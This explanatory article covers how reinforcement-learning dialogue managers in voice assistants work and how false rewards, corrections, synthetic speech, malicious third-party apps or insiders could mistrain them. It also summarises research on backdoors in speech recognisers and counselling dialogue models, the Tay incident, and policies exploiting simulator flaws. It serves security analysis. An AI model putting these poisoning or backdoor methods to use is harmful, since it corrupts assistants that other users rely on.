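# Mistraining reinforcement-learning dialogue managers: how false feedback could corrupt a spoken assistant

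## How a spoken assistant learns what to do next

Mistraining means deliberately giving a learning assistant bad experience so that it later responds wrongly to legitimate users. In a spoken assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, the target is the dialogue manager, the part that tracks the conversation and decides what to do next. Engineers can write the dialogue manager's rules by hand, or they can let the program work them out by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for how well each one turned out, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Because a dialogue manager trained this way learns from its experience, anyone who can falsify the scores, or the recorded conversations behind them, may be able to change what the assistant does for other people.

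Siri appeared in 2011, Alexa in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016. Bispham's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (2020), lists web searches, e-mail, personal banking and control of household devices among the tasks people were using such assistants for by then. When an assistant controls household devices, a wrong response can have physical effects.

### From a spoken command to an action

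Before a spoken assistant processes a command such as "turn off the heating", a small program on the device checks a constantly overwritten buffer of sound for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects the wake word, the device streams the sound that follows to the provider's servers, because speech and language processing need more computing power than the device has. In the classical design, five components then handle the command in turn.

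Speech recognition converts sound into words. An acoustic model matches sounds to units of speech, and a language model estimates which sequences of words are likely. Many systems pass on a list of candidate sentences, each with a confidence score, so "turn off the heating" may arrive with "turn up the heating" scored only slightly lower.

Language understanding extracts a meaning from the words. A common format has a domain (home control), an intent (switch something off) and slots, which hold the details of the request (device: heating). Dialogue management uses this meaning and the earlier conversation to pick an action. It might carry out the command, ask "Did you say off?", or ask which room the user means. Response generation then carries out the chosen action by composing a reply, operating the boiler, or both. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound.

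The dialogue manager has two parts. The state tracker keeps a running record of the conversation, and the dialogue policy maps that record to the next action. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review of the field by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), divides the record into the user's goal, the intent behind the latest utterance, and the history of the dialogue so far. If the user says "the heating" and, a turn later, "actually, just upstairs", the tracker has to combine the two utterances into one goal, and the policy receives only the result.

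### Hand-written and learned policies

A hand-written policy is usually a flow chart in which boxes stand for states and actions, and arrows stand for the things a user might say. For the heating command, if the intent is "switch off" and the device slot holds "heating", the chart could tell the assistant to check whether the house has several heating zones. If it does, the assistant asks which one; otherwise it sends the command. Designers can read such a chart and predict what the assistant will do. Bispham considers this predictability the chart's main merit because it limits error and unintended behaviour.

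This approach is laborious and fragile. Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30 per cent in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces, so a designer has to provide a recovery path for every plausible mishearing. The number of paths grows quickly as the assistant takes on more tasks.

One alternative is to train a policy to imitate the responses in a collection of recorded dialogues. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) give three objections in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*. The recorded behaviour may not have been good, imitation does not account for how an action affects the rest of the conversation, and no collection covers more than a fraction of the situations that can arise. Reinforcement learning avoids the first two problems because it scores actions by their outcomes.

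Hand-written rules still constrain the learned policies in this tradition. Casanueva and colleagues use action masks, which block certain actions in certain states, such as booking a hotel before the user has given dates. Young and colleagues mention similar business rules, such as requiring a password before a money transfer. These rules speed up learning because the policy has fewer foolish options to try. They also limit what anyone could teach the policy to do, as long as the rules stay outside the learning process.

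For a long time, learned policies remained in research. In 2019 Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith wrote in *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* that the assistants then on the market chose their actions by hand-crafted rules, and that nobody had yet put managers based on reinforcement learning into practice. This seems a fair description of the commercial home assistants of the period, but it is a little too strong for the field as a whole. Research groups had already run statistical dialogue managers on a public telephone line giving bus times in Pittsburgh, where, according to Young and colleagues, they consistently beat the conventional system.

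### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary. A state is the situation as the tracker records it: the user seems to want the heating off, and the assistant has not yet confirmed this. An action is one of the moves open to the policy. After each action the system receives a reward, a number that tells it how good the outcome was. In dialogue research every turn typically costs one point, and a successful conversation earns twenty at the end. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation, with later ones counting slightly less:

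R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive turns, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Because the return covers the whole conversation, a clarifying question that loses a point now can still be the best move if it prevents a failure later.

Many methods work by estimating, for each state *s* and action *a*, a quantity Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking *a* in *s* and behaving well afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is simple, since it picks the action with the highest Q. Q-learning, one of the best-known of these methods, corrects the estimate after every turn:

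Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the old value with". The reward just received is *r*, and *s′* is the conversation's new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among all the actions *a′* available in that state. The bracket is the gap between the action's value as estimated from the latest experience and its old value in the table. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap to close.

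In an invented example, the assistant is unsure whether it heard "off" or "up", and its estimate for simply carrying out "off" is 10. It carries out "off", the guess is right, and the conversation ends with a reward of 19 (20 for success minus 1 for the turn). There is no next state, so the middle term is zero. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 10 + 0.1 × (19 − 10) = 10.9. If the guess had been wrong and the conversation had ended there, the reward would have been −1 and the estimate would have dropped to 8.9. The update uses *r* rather than the user's real wishes, so whatever produces *r* determines whether the estimate rises or falls.

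A policy that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so learning systems also explore. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. In experiments by Casanueva and colleagues, ε started at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the algorithm, and fell to 0.05 over 4,000 dialogues, leaving one action in twenty random.

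Two alternatives to Q-learning also take the reward as given. Young and colleagues describe a method that waits until a dialogue is over, adds its return to a running total for each state and action visited, and divides by the number of visits. This gives every dialogue equal weight in the average, whereas a fixed learning rate gives recent dialogues more influence than old ones. Policy-gradient methods use no table of values and directly adjust the probabilities of the actions, raising those that preceded high returns.

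Most dialogue systems trained by reinforcement learning improve one global policy over conversations with many users, according to *AURA* (2025), a study of conversational surveys. If one household's conversations train such a policy to carry out "turn off the heating" without confirmation, the assistant will do the same in other households.

### Misheard speech and the belief state

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows the state. With speech it never fully does, because it can't observe the user's goal directly and has only a noisy transcription of what the user said. A tracker that commits to the most likely transcription will sometimes choose the wrong one and carry the error through the rest of the conversation.

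The remedy that Young and colleagues review is to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over what the user may want, in place of a single guess. The mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" that the system never sees the state itself, only evidence about it. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the probabilities of each observation in each state, the rewards, the discount factor and a starting belief. After each turn the tracker applies Bayes' rule:

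b′(s′) = η P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states *s* carries the old belief *b* forward, allowing for the chance that the user's goal has changed since the last action *a*. The factor P(o | s′, a) then weights each possible new state *s′* by how well it explains the latest observation *o*, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that after the first hearing, the tracker gives "heating off" a probability of 55 per cent, "heating up" 35 per cent and "lighting off" 10 per cent. The assistant asks the user to repeat the request, the user's goal stays the same, and the new sound fits the three readings in the ratio 6:3:1. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives about 74, 24 and 2 per cent. Two unclear hearings have together made "heating off" reasonably likely. Young and colleagues describe this as rewarding the user's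 persistence, because a reading that repeatedly appears among the candidates gains probability even if it never leads by much.

The dialogue policy then maps beliefs to actions, and the Q-values are defined over beliefs instead of known states. Computing an exact solution is infeasible, since even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, and as many actions and observations. Practical systems keep only the most likely hypotheses, or track each slot separately, and give the policy a summary of typically 5 to 25 features, such as the probability of the top hypothesis. The policy learns from this summary, so what it learns in one conversation carries over to others with similar features, even if their wording differs.

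### The standard task reward

Casanueva and colleagues built a benchmark with PyDial, an open-source toolkit for spoken dialogue systems. The benchmark's reward is typical of the field. A dialogue scores 20 if it fulfils the user's goal and 0 if it does not, minus one point for each turn. Dialogues are limited to 25 turns, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A success in five turns scores 15, and a failure that runs to the limit scores −25.

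Those two figures are enough to work out when a policy should ask for confirmation. If a confirming question adds one turn and raises the chance of success to 99 per cent, asking is worth 0.99 × 20 − 2 = 17.8, ignoring the discount. Acting at once is worth 0.55 × 20 − 1 = 10 at a belief of 55 per cent, and 18.4 at 97 per cent. The two choices are worth the same at 94 per cent, so the policy should ask below that belief and act above it. This threshold follows from the rewards rather than from a rule a programmer wrote, so different rewards would move it.

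The benchmark has 18 tasks. Simulated users look for restaurants in Cambridge, restaurants in San Francisco, or laptops, and each search is tested under six conditions, with 0, 15 or 30 per cent of the users' meanings corrupted before they reach the dialogue manager. After 4,000 training dialogues, the best learned policy, trained with an algorithm called GP-SARSA, succeeded in an average of 80.7 per cent of test dialogues, compared with 92.1 per cent for a carefully hand-written policy. The gap was small for Cambridge restaurants (94.4 against 96.5 per cent), where users could set only three search constraints, and wide for laptops (66.1 against 89.1 per cent), where they could set eleven.

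The learned policies were optimising a reward that combined success with brevity, in a balance set by their designers, so a policy could succeed less often and still earn more. For Cambridge restaurants at 15 per cent error, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, succeeded less often than the hand-written policy, 93.4 against 96.7 per cent, but earned a higher average reward, 11.9 against 11.0. The reward formula implies that DQN's dialogues were shorter, averaging about 6.8 turns against 8.3.

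Young and colleagues present a result more favourable to learning. In a simulated tourist-information task with the same form of reward, a trained policy matched a hand-coded one when errors were rare and beat it as they became more common. The two findings are compatible. The algorithm that trained the policy needed around 100,000 dialogues, 25 times as many as the PyDial comparison used. Neither experiment is evidence about a commercial assistant with thousands of functions.

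*Bridging Reasoning and Action* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) still follows the convention of deducting one point per turn. With dialogues limited to 30 turns, it gives 60 points for completing every part of a request, 5 for completing a single part and −30 for failure.

### Live users, stored dialogues and simulators

This kind of reward requires knowing whether the dialogue succeeded. When a program simulates the user, success can be checked against the goal it started with. Real users seldom report whether a dialogue succeeded, so a system that learns from them has to rely on a reward estimator, a model that infers the reward from the conversation. The reliability of the reward therefore depends on where the training dialogues come from, and there are three main sources.

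In online learning, the policy updates itself during live conversations, based on how users react to its actions. These conversations provide realistic training data, but they are slow to collect and unpleasant for the first users, who meet a half-trained assistant. Online learning was hardly practical with older algorithms that needed 100,000 dialogues. GP-SARSA and similar methods need far fewer, and Young and colleagues report that researchers had used GP-SARSA to train a policy directly with human users.

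Offline learning uses stored dialogues, so no user suffers from the experiments. Q-learning can work this way because its update does not require that the policy being trained chose the recorded actions. But the records contain only what an earlier policy did. If that policy always confirmed before switching off the heating, they contain no evidence of what happens without confirmation. Young and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find collections of dialogues varied enough to yield a policy much different from the one that produced them.

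The third source is a user simulator, a program that stands in for the user so that a dialogue policy can be trained without people. PyDial's simulator generates an agenda of things to say and follows it, with 26 parameters controlling habits such as how often the user repeats something. It draws fresh values for every dialogue, so each one has, in effect, a different user. A separate model with 41 parameters adds the recognition errors. Most published figures are based on simulated dialogues because they are easy to produce in large numbers, but they are a weak guide to real performance. Young and colleagues found that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulator. Without anyone intending it, a policy can learn to rely on the simulator's flaws, scoring very well against that simulator and then doing poorly in the field. They suggest testing against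 a different simulator as a partial remedy.

An operator can combine the three, for instance by training a policy on a simulator first and refining it on live traffic.

### When the policy is the whole model

In assistants built on large language models, the model does much of what a tracker and a policy used to do separately. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) describes the older Alexa as constrained by pattern matching and intent classification, which forced users to say set phrases such as "Alexa, ask" followed by an application's name. In Alexa+, language models handle the conversation. According to Amazon, they can also make several calls to outside services in sequence, so that one request can book a restaurant table and text the details to a friend. Amazon acknowledges that such models can give different answers to the same question,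 which is a problem in an assistant that controls devices in a home, and says it built additional systems to ground the answers.

Many current designs are still cascades, which run speech recognition, then a language model, then speech synthesis. Others are end-to-end models, in which a single network takes in speech and produces speech. *X-Talk* (2025) argues that a well-built cascade can match or exceed the end-to-end approach. *WavAlign* (2026), which works on end-to-end models, acknowledges that open models of this type do not consistently surpass strong cascades. Some models fall between the two designs. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a single model that infers a transcript, then a written reply, then the speech.

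Separate learned policies are also still in use. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, one language model infers unstated constraints, such as that hotel check-in must follow the flight's arrival, and a second model checks these by questioning the first. The constraints that pass are added to the dialogue state as slots and values. A conventional policy, trained by reinforcement learning against a simulator, then picks the action. On one standard set of tasks, the best version succeeded in 72 per cent of simulated dialogues, compared with 38 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the added constraints.

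An end-to-end model may have no separate dialogue manager. *WavAlign* applies reinforcement learning to the spoken dialogue model itself, using preference data (records of which of two responses people preferred) or similar judgements by another AI system. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses explicit rewards to improve turn-taking in a model that can listen and speak at the same time. In this literature, "policy" usually means the entire model, with everything said so far as its state and the next fragment of text or sound as its action. The parameters that a reward adjusts are therefore not limited to a small table of household commands. They also produce the assistant's wording, tone and answers on unrelated subjects, so a reward meant for one of these can disturb the others.

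## What mistraining means and who could attempt it

Most known attacks on voice assistants leave the assistant unchanged. In one reported case, someone opened a house door from outside by shouting a command to Siri. Researchers have also hidden commands in sounds too high for people to hear. Both attacks exploit an existing weakness in the system, and Bispham calls them passive. An active attack changes the system so that it responds wrongly to speech it used to handle correctly.

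Mistraining is active in this sense, and its effects can last longer and spread further than those of a hidden command, which acts on the device that hears it. A mistrained policy keeps choosing the wrong response after the attacker has left, and if the provider runs one policy for all users, it does so in homes the attacker never reached. Bispham classes mistraining as data poisoning, which means corrupting any material from which a system learns. Falsifying the rewards in particular is usually called reward poisoning.

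### Bispham's account of the attack

Bispham's own experiments tested passive attacks, in which she hid commands in nonsense words and in sentences that seemed to be about something else. She discusses active attacks in little more than a page and reports no experiments on them. Providers want their assistants to keep improving through contact with users, and she suggests that an attacker could abuse this with, for example, inconsistent input over time, incongruous feedback during a dialogue, and inappropriate corrections of the assistant's responses.

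She gives no examples, so the ones here build on the heating command from earlier. An attacker who gives inconsistent input might say "turn it down" and mean the heating one day and the music the next, so the phrase has no stable link to an action. Incongruous feedback would be a complaint after the assistant has correctly switched the heating off, or thanks after it has done the wrong thing. An inappropriate correction, such as "No, I said up", also specifies the response the attacker wants the assistant to learn.

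False complaints and corrections change the reward. If an attacker complains after the assistant correctly switches the heating off, and the system records a failure, its estimate of that action's value drops just as it would after a real mistake. Inconsistent input mainly makes it harder for the assistant to infer what the user wants, so it seems better suited to making the assistant unreliable than to training it to make one particular error.

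Bispham describes two possible results. One is a kind of denial of service, in which many speakers reject the assistant's correct interpretations of legitimate commands. This would lower the estimated value of carrying out those commands, so the policy would shift towards actions the attackers have not rejected, such as asking the user to repeat the request. The effect would last until the operator repaired the policy, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack ends when the attackers stop flooding the server with traffic.

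The other result is an incongruous response to a chosen input, such as turning the heating up whenever someone says "turn off the heating". This looks harder than disabling a function, which only requires attackers to reject what the assistant normally does. To reward a particular wrong action, they have to wait until the assistant tries it, and a trained policy may explore only rarely. Otherwise they have to lower the value of every higher-valued action until the wrong one ranks highest, or rely on the system to learn from spoken corrections.

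Bispham compares such attacks to deliberately causing the kinds of shifts in sound and meaning that words naturally undergo over time. The operator can't simply stop the assistant from changing its responses, because the assistant is allowed to learn partly so that it can follow real changes in how people talk.

### The "Decide" stage

Bispham compares attacks on speech interfaces using the Observe-Orient-Decide-Act (OODA) loop, American military strategist John Boyd's model of conflict. Each side observes its surroundings, works out what they mean, decides what to do and acts, which changes what the other side observes next. Bispham preferred it to the cyber kill chain, a common model of malware attacks, because the kill chain's linear sequence doesn't fit the circular pattern of a spoken exchange.

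She maps the microphone to Observe, speech recognition and language understanding to Orient, the dialogue manager to Decide, and response generation and speech synthesis to Act. She places each attack at the stage where the attacker gains control. Plain-speech commands and inaudible commands belong at Observe. Commands hidden in noise, music, nonsense words or unrelated sentences belong at Orient, because they cause the assistant to mishear or misunderstand.

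None of the attacks Bispham knew of belonged at the Decide stage. In a hand-written dialogue manager, fixed rules map each interpretation to an action, so an attacker who wants a different action has to change the interpretation first. Bispham concedes that "Decide" was a misnomer for the assistants of the time. Mistraining would be the first attack to belong at that stage. Even if the microphone picked up a false complaint perfectly and the language software understood every word, the dialogue policy would still learn the wrong behaviour from it.

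The loop shows an exchange between an assistant and a speaker, but not how the policy changes between exchanges. That happens in a second, slower loop, in which the system stores conversations, turns them into rewards and updates the policy. Someone with access to the stored data could interfere without making a sound. Bispham's thesis does not consider this possibility because it covers only attacks that arrive as sound.

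Bispham called mistraining hypothetical in 2020 because commercial assistants still used hand-written policies, although providers were already using recordings of their customers to improve speech recognition. She expected it to become a real issue once companies sold assistants based on reinforcement learning. Research systems with learned policies had existed for years. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes NJFun, an experimental spoken system that helped people find things to do in New Jersey. It learned its policy from conversations with users, and its performance measurably improved. Such a system could therefore in principle have been mistrained well before 2020, though few people would have had a motive to try.

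### Microsoft's Tay

Bispham's main example of an active attack is Tay, a text chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft said in its apology, archived in the AI Incident Database, that it had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before release.

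Users nevertheless got Tay to post racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of Tay's release, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to a Wikipedia article included in the AI Incident Database. The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the apology, did not explain what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had both repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Under Bispham's definitions, getting Tay to repeat a phrase would be a passive attack, because repetition involves no learning. The attack would be active only if Tay later used the phrase with other people. The tweets aren't enough to determine how much of each took place, especially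 as a *Washington Post* journalist suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun editing some of them during the day.

Even if Tay did learn the offensive language, it is an imperfect analogy for a mistrained dialogue manager. Tay imitated the way people talked and had no task to complete, so there was no task reward to falsify. Its attackers supplied bad examples, which is data poisoning rather than reward poisoning. An assistant of the kind described earlier has a policy that picks from a fixed set of actions, so swearing at it would not teach it to swear. The policy would change only if the system treated the swearing as a sign that the last action had failed.

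The analogy is stronger when it comes to access. The people who attacked Tay coordinated their use of a channel that was open to everyone, so they did not have to break into Microsoft's computers. The company's tests had not prepared it for this. A spoken assistant that learns from the public would be similarly exposed, although its users reach it through separate devices and accounts instead of one public feed. Tay is also a closer match for assistants whose language model learns by imitating recorded conversations.

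### An earlier warning about learning from users

Bispham writes that Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) had also predicted such attacks in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*. Their warning is slightly different, because they discuss safety in terms of accidents, which they define as unintended or harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. In their section on reinforcement learning, they say that a badly specified reward or set of permitted actions can be catastrophic, especially in agents that learn from users in real time, and they cite a study of Tay. They are concerned about a designer who writes the wrong reward, whereas Bispham's attacker falsifies the input to a reward that may be well designed.

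Some of their concerns apply to both cases. A system that learns during live use can change after its developers have tested it, so good test results before release are a less reliable guide to its later behavior. Exploration adds to the risk because the system tries unproven actions on real people. Henderson and colleagues come closest to discussing deliberate poisoning in a separate section on bias, where they observe that dialogue collections from online platforms are hard to filter by hand and may contain subtle campaigns to influence opinion.

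One of their experiments is also relevant, although they designed it to study privacy. They took 10,000 pairs of lines from technical-support chats and added ten invented secrets, each consisting of a five-word key and a five-word answer. After training on this mixture, a text dialogue model gave the secret answer to a key with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. The secrets were harder to extract when their words came from the chats. Still, they made up only about one training example in a thousand, and that was enough to plant fixed responses to chosen phrases. The model learned by imitation, so the experiment did not test the effect of false rewards.

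### What each attacker could falsify

Bispham defines the attacker as any agent able to produce sound in the assistant's surroundings. This includes a bored teenager and a criminal with thousands of hacked computers, but excludes the provider's own staff. What an attacker can falsify depends on their kind of access.

| Attacker | Can falsify | Has no direct control over |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Their own commands, reactions and corrections | Other people's conversations, stored rewards |
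| Many automated speakers or accounts | The same things, in bulk and from what look like separate users | Stored rewards and dialogues |
| Third-party voice application | What happens after the assistant opens the application, and so how real users react | Conversations outside the application |
| Insider in the data pipeline | Stored dialogues and rewards, and perhaps the model itself | Records and checks that other staff control |

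A single user falsifies behaviour, which the system must convert into a numerical reward. A false complaint lowers that reward only if the reward estimator treats it as a sign of failure. In a policy shared by millions of households, one person's false complaints are a small part of the total feedback. They would have far more effect if the assistant kept a separate policy for each home, but the victims would then be the people who live there. Speaker recognition would not protect against a member of the household, who is an authorised user.

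Automation removes the limit on how much false feedback an attacker can give. Bispham suggests that bots able to mimic human speech could assist an attack, and He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*, show that an assistant can accept even crude synthetic speech. They consider malware that plays commands through the speakers of a computer near the device. The commands consist of short fragments of unrelated recordings of the person the attacker wants to imitate. When the recordings contained all the necessary sounds, Alexa correctly recognised 93.8 per cent of the commands. When the application required a close match to the authorised user's voice, half the commands still succeeded with only 30 seconds of recorded speech, and 80 per cent succeeded with four minutes.

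These figures come from 20 voice profiles that the researchers set up with a speech synthesiser instead of live speakers, so the rate of successful voice matches may differ for real customers. They also tested only single commands and did not try to teach Alexa anything. To mistrain an assistant, an automated speaker would have to hold many conversations with it, reacting to what it did. Machines can keep a spoken exchange going by accident. Bispham recounts how a Google Home and an Amazon Echo got into an endless loop, each taking the other's answers as commands.

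Bispham's most speculative suggestion is that an attacker might deliberately start a target system drifting from normal English into a language that people cannot follow. This drift happened in an experiment by other researchers, in which two bots were learning to negotiate with each other by reinforcement learning. But both bots were training for the same task, and an assistant that also serves ordinary households would keep receiving feedback from people who speak normally.

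A third-party voice application is a service, such as a bank's or a game maker's, that customers open through the assistant. Bispham cites researchers who showed that attackers can upload malicious applications with misleading functions, and others who studied how similar-sounding names could make a request for "Capital One" open an application called "capital won". These studies were about privacy, disinformation and hijacked requests, but such applications could also mistrain an assistant that learns from feedback. If an application annoyed the user by failing on purpose, a reward estimator that attributed the annoyance to the assistant's last action would penalise a choice that may have been correct. An application that wrongly reported success could lead the estimator to reward a wrong choice, at least until the user noticed.

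An insider can change rewards directly, without having to influence an estimator. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) studies systems that learn from a fixed set of stored experience, and assumes an attacker who can edit the rewards in it. The attacker picks a target policy and looks for the smallest set of changes that will make the system learn it. The paper shows that the attacker can do this by changing only the rewards, leaving the recorded states and actions intact. It analyses two mathematically simple learners, neither of which is a dialogue system.

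Inside access may also reveal the learner's internal state. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an attacker who adjusts the false rewards to that state with one who does not. When the limits on the attack are loose, the time the adaptive attacker needs to force the target policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The time for the simple non-adaptive attack grows exponentially, which soon makes it impractical. Ordinary users see what the assistant does but not its value estimates, so they would have to guess how much their false feedback had changed those estimates.

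An insider could also tamper with the model directly. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, assume an attacker who compromises a speech recogniser during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. They trained in a backdoor, a wrong response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger was one person's natural voice, so the attacker did not need to be near the victim afterwards. The backdoor worked 90.2 per cent of the time in one recogniser and 97.0 per cent in another, and other speakers seldom or never set it off. The method changes how the assistant transcribes speech but does not alter its dialogue policy.

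*New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, describes the need for access to training data as a limitation of reward poisoning. This limitation is weaker for an assistant that learns from live conversations, because every customer supplies a little of the training data. Unlike an insider, however, an ordinary customer cannot choose the rewards exactly.

### The search for a direct experiment

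Five searches of arXiv, an open archive of research papers, on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that poisons the learned policy of a spoken dialogue system. Such an experiment may exist in journals, conference proceedings or company reports that are not on arXiv. The searches did find attacks on other parts of spoken assistants, and one on a text-based dialogue system.

*VenoMave* (2020) poisons the training of speech recognisers to make a system hear, for example, "eight" as "nine". It calls poisoning a neglected threat, even though practitioners in a survey of 28 organisations had ranked it as the most serious threat to machine learning. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) examines language models that take speech as input, and uses a 220-millisecond typewriter click as a trigger. In the transcription test, the researchers corrupted 5 per cent of the training samples so that the click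 would produce a fixed sentence. Other tests concerned the speaker's emotion, gender and age. All these tasks concern what the system hears, and none involves deciding what an assistant should do next.

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) ran the nearest experiment, described in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They poisoned text systems that guide a user towards a goal over several exchanges. Their main case is psychological counselling. They imagine two people who sign up to contribute training conversations, one as the client and the other as the counsellor, and secretly work together. The pair have more power than ordinary users because they write both sides of each conversation, but less than an insider because they can't alter anyone else's dialogues or the training itself. In their conversations, an ordinary-looking expression from the client leads to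 replies that push the attackers' preferred intervention.

Xia and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. The first corrupts only the reply immediately after the trigger, the second steers the user along a planned route of three replies, and the third steers the user over 15 replies while the user responds freely. All three largely succeeded on two language models and two collections of counselling dialogues, and the systems mostly kept their normal quality when the trigger was absent. The number of corrupted replies was less than 10 per cent of the number of exchanges in the clean training data.

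This is good evidence that poisoned conversations can change how a system guides someone, beyond a single bad answer. However, the researchers wrote the poisoned dialogues with the help of a language model and added them to the training data themselves, assuming that a developer would have accepted them. Their systems also learned by imitating the counsellor's replies, without rewards, so the experiment can't show whether false complaints or false praise would have a similar effect.

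Researchers could test that on the PyDial benchmark, where simulated users already supply the measure of success. They would have some of those users report failure after successful dialogues, train a policy on the mixture of honest and false reports, and see how well it works for the honest users. But simulated users can report failure directly, while a system serving real customers usually has to infer it from what they say and do.

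## How a user's behaviour becomes a reward

A learning update takes the reward as given. But a spoken assistant can't directly measure whether it did what the user wanted, so its designers have to construct the reward from what they can record. They can ask for a rating, check whether a task was completed, infer success from the user's later behaviour, or train a model to estimate it from the whole conversation. All of these measures are inaccurate even with honest users, which makes false feedback from a dishonest user harder to detect.

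### Ratings

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes training a dialogue policy from scratch on telephone calls with real people. The system gave information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. The researchers recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them randomly generated assignments. A typical one was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, participants pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the assignment and 0 if not. The reward followed the usual formula, with 20 points for a 1 and one point off per turn. The system updated its policy after every call, 2,960 times in 24 days.

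The policy began by acting at random. After 680 dialogues, its user-rated success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to develop. As training continued, performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 dialogues instead of settling. Halfway through, users' ratings began to diverge from the number of assignments the system had actually completed.

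Because the researchers had set the assignments, they could compare each rating with what the system had provided.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from users | Policy trained on a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Rated successful by the user | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Assignment fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Completed assignments rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
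| Uncompleted assignments rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Participants were poor at recognising failure, and they became worse at it as the system improved. Gašić and colleagues suggest that users easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but tend to assume that a sensible system has succeeded. Some participants also forgot what the assignment required, which affects the completion figures too, since a caller who never asks for the postcode may never hear it.

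Such mistakes shrink the difference in reward between success and failure, which the policy learns from. In the 2,960 training dialogues, a completed assignment earned an average of 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points for success, and an uncompleted one earned 0.57 × 20 = 11.4. The difference was 7.4 points, when it should have been 20. In the earlier heating example, the best policy was to ask for confirmation whenever the assistant's belief was below 94 per cent. With ratings this unreliable, that threshold would drop to about 85 per cent, so the assistant would learn to act on less certain guesses even if every user rated honestly.

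Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In simulation, giving a policy the wrong reward 30 per cent of the time lowered its success rate much more than corrupting up to half of the user's input. The researchers also retrained one policy on 1,952 of the recorded dialogues and another on only the 1,362 in which the rating agreed with the completion check. The second policy did better in simulated tests, despite having 30 per cent less data.

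To give this kind of system false feedback, an attacker only has to press the wrong key. Praise after a failure would look like the most common honest mistake, but a complaint after a success would stand out more, because honest users complained after only 6 per cent of completed assignments.

### Checks of task completion

A completion check compares what the user wanted with what the system did, and awards the success points only if the two match. It requires someone to know what the user wanted, and can go wrong even then. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a participant who had to get a restaurant's phone number and address but asked only for the number. The participant was satisfied and recorded a success, but the check recorded a failure.

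Outside the laboratory, users choose their own goals and rarely state them fully. The operator can still record whether the software completed the action it attempted. For the heating command, the log might show that the boiler accepted the signal to switch off. The log entry would be the same if the assistant had misheard "up" as "off", so the wrong action would earn as high a reward as the right one.

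A speaker cannot easily falsify the boiler's reply, but they can make requests they do not mean and accept whatever the assistant does. The log then fills with wrong interpretations that look successful. A malicious third-party application can give false feedback more easily, since it may supply the completion report itself.

A system is harder to mislead with false ratings if it learns only from dialogues where two signals agree. According to Su and colleagues, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues did this in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), training only on dialogues in which the user's rating matched the completion check. A false complaint about a completed task then removes a good example from the training data but can't turn it into a bad one. The filter also discards many dialogues. When Su and colleagues applied it, they needed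 about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. Because the filter depends on knowing the user's goal, it suits paid trials better than ordinary homes.

### Implicit feedback

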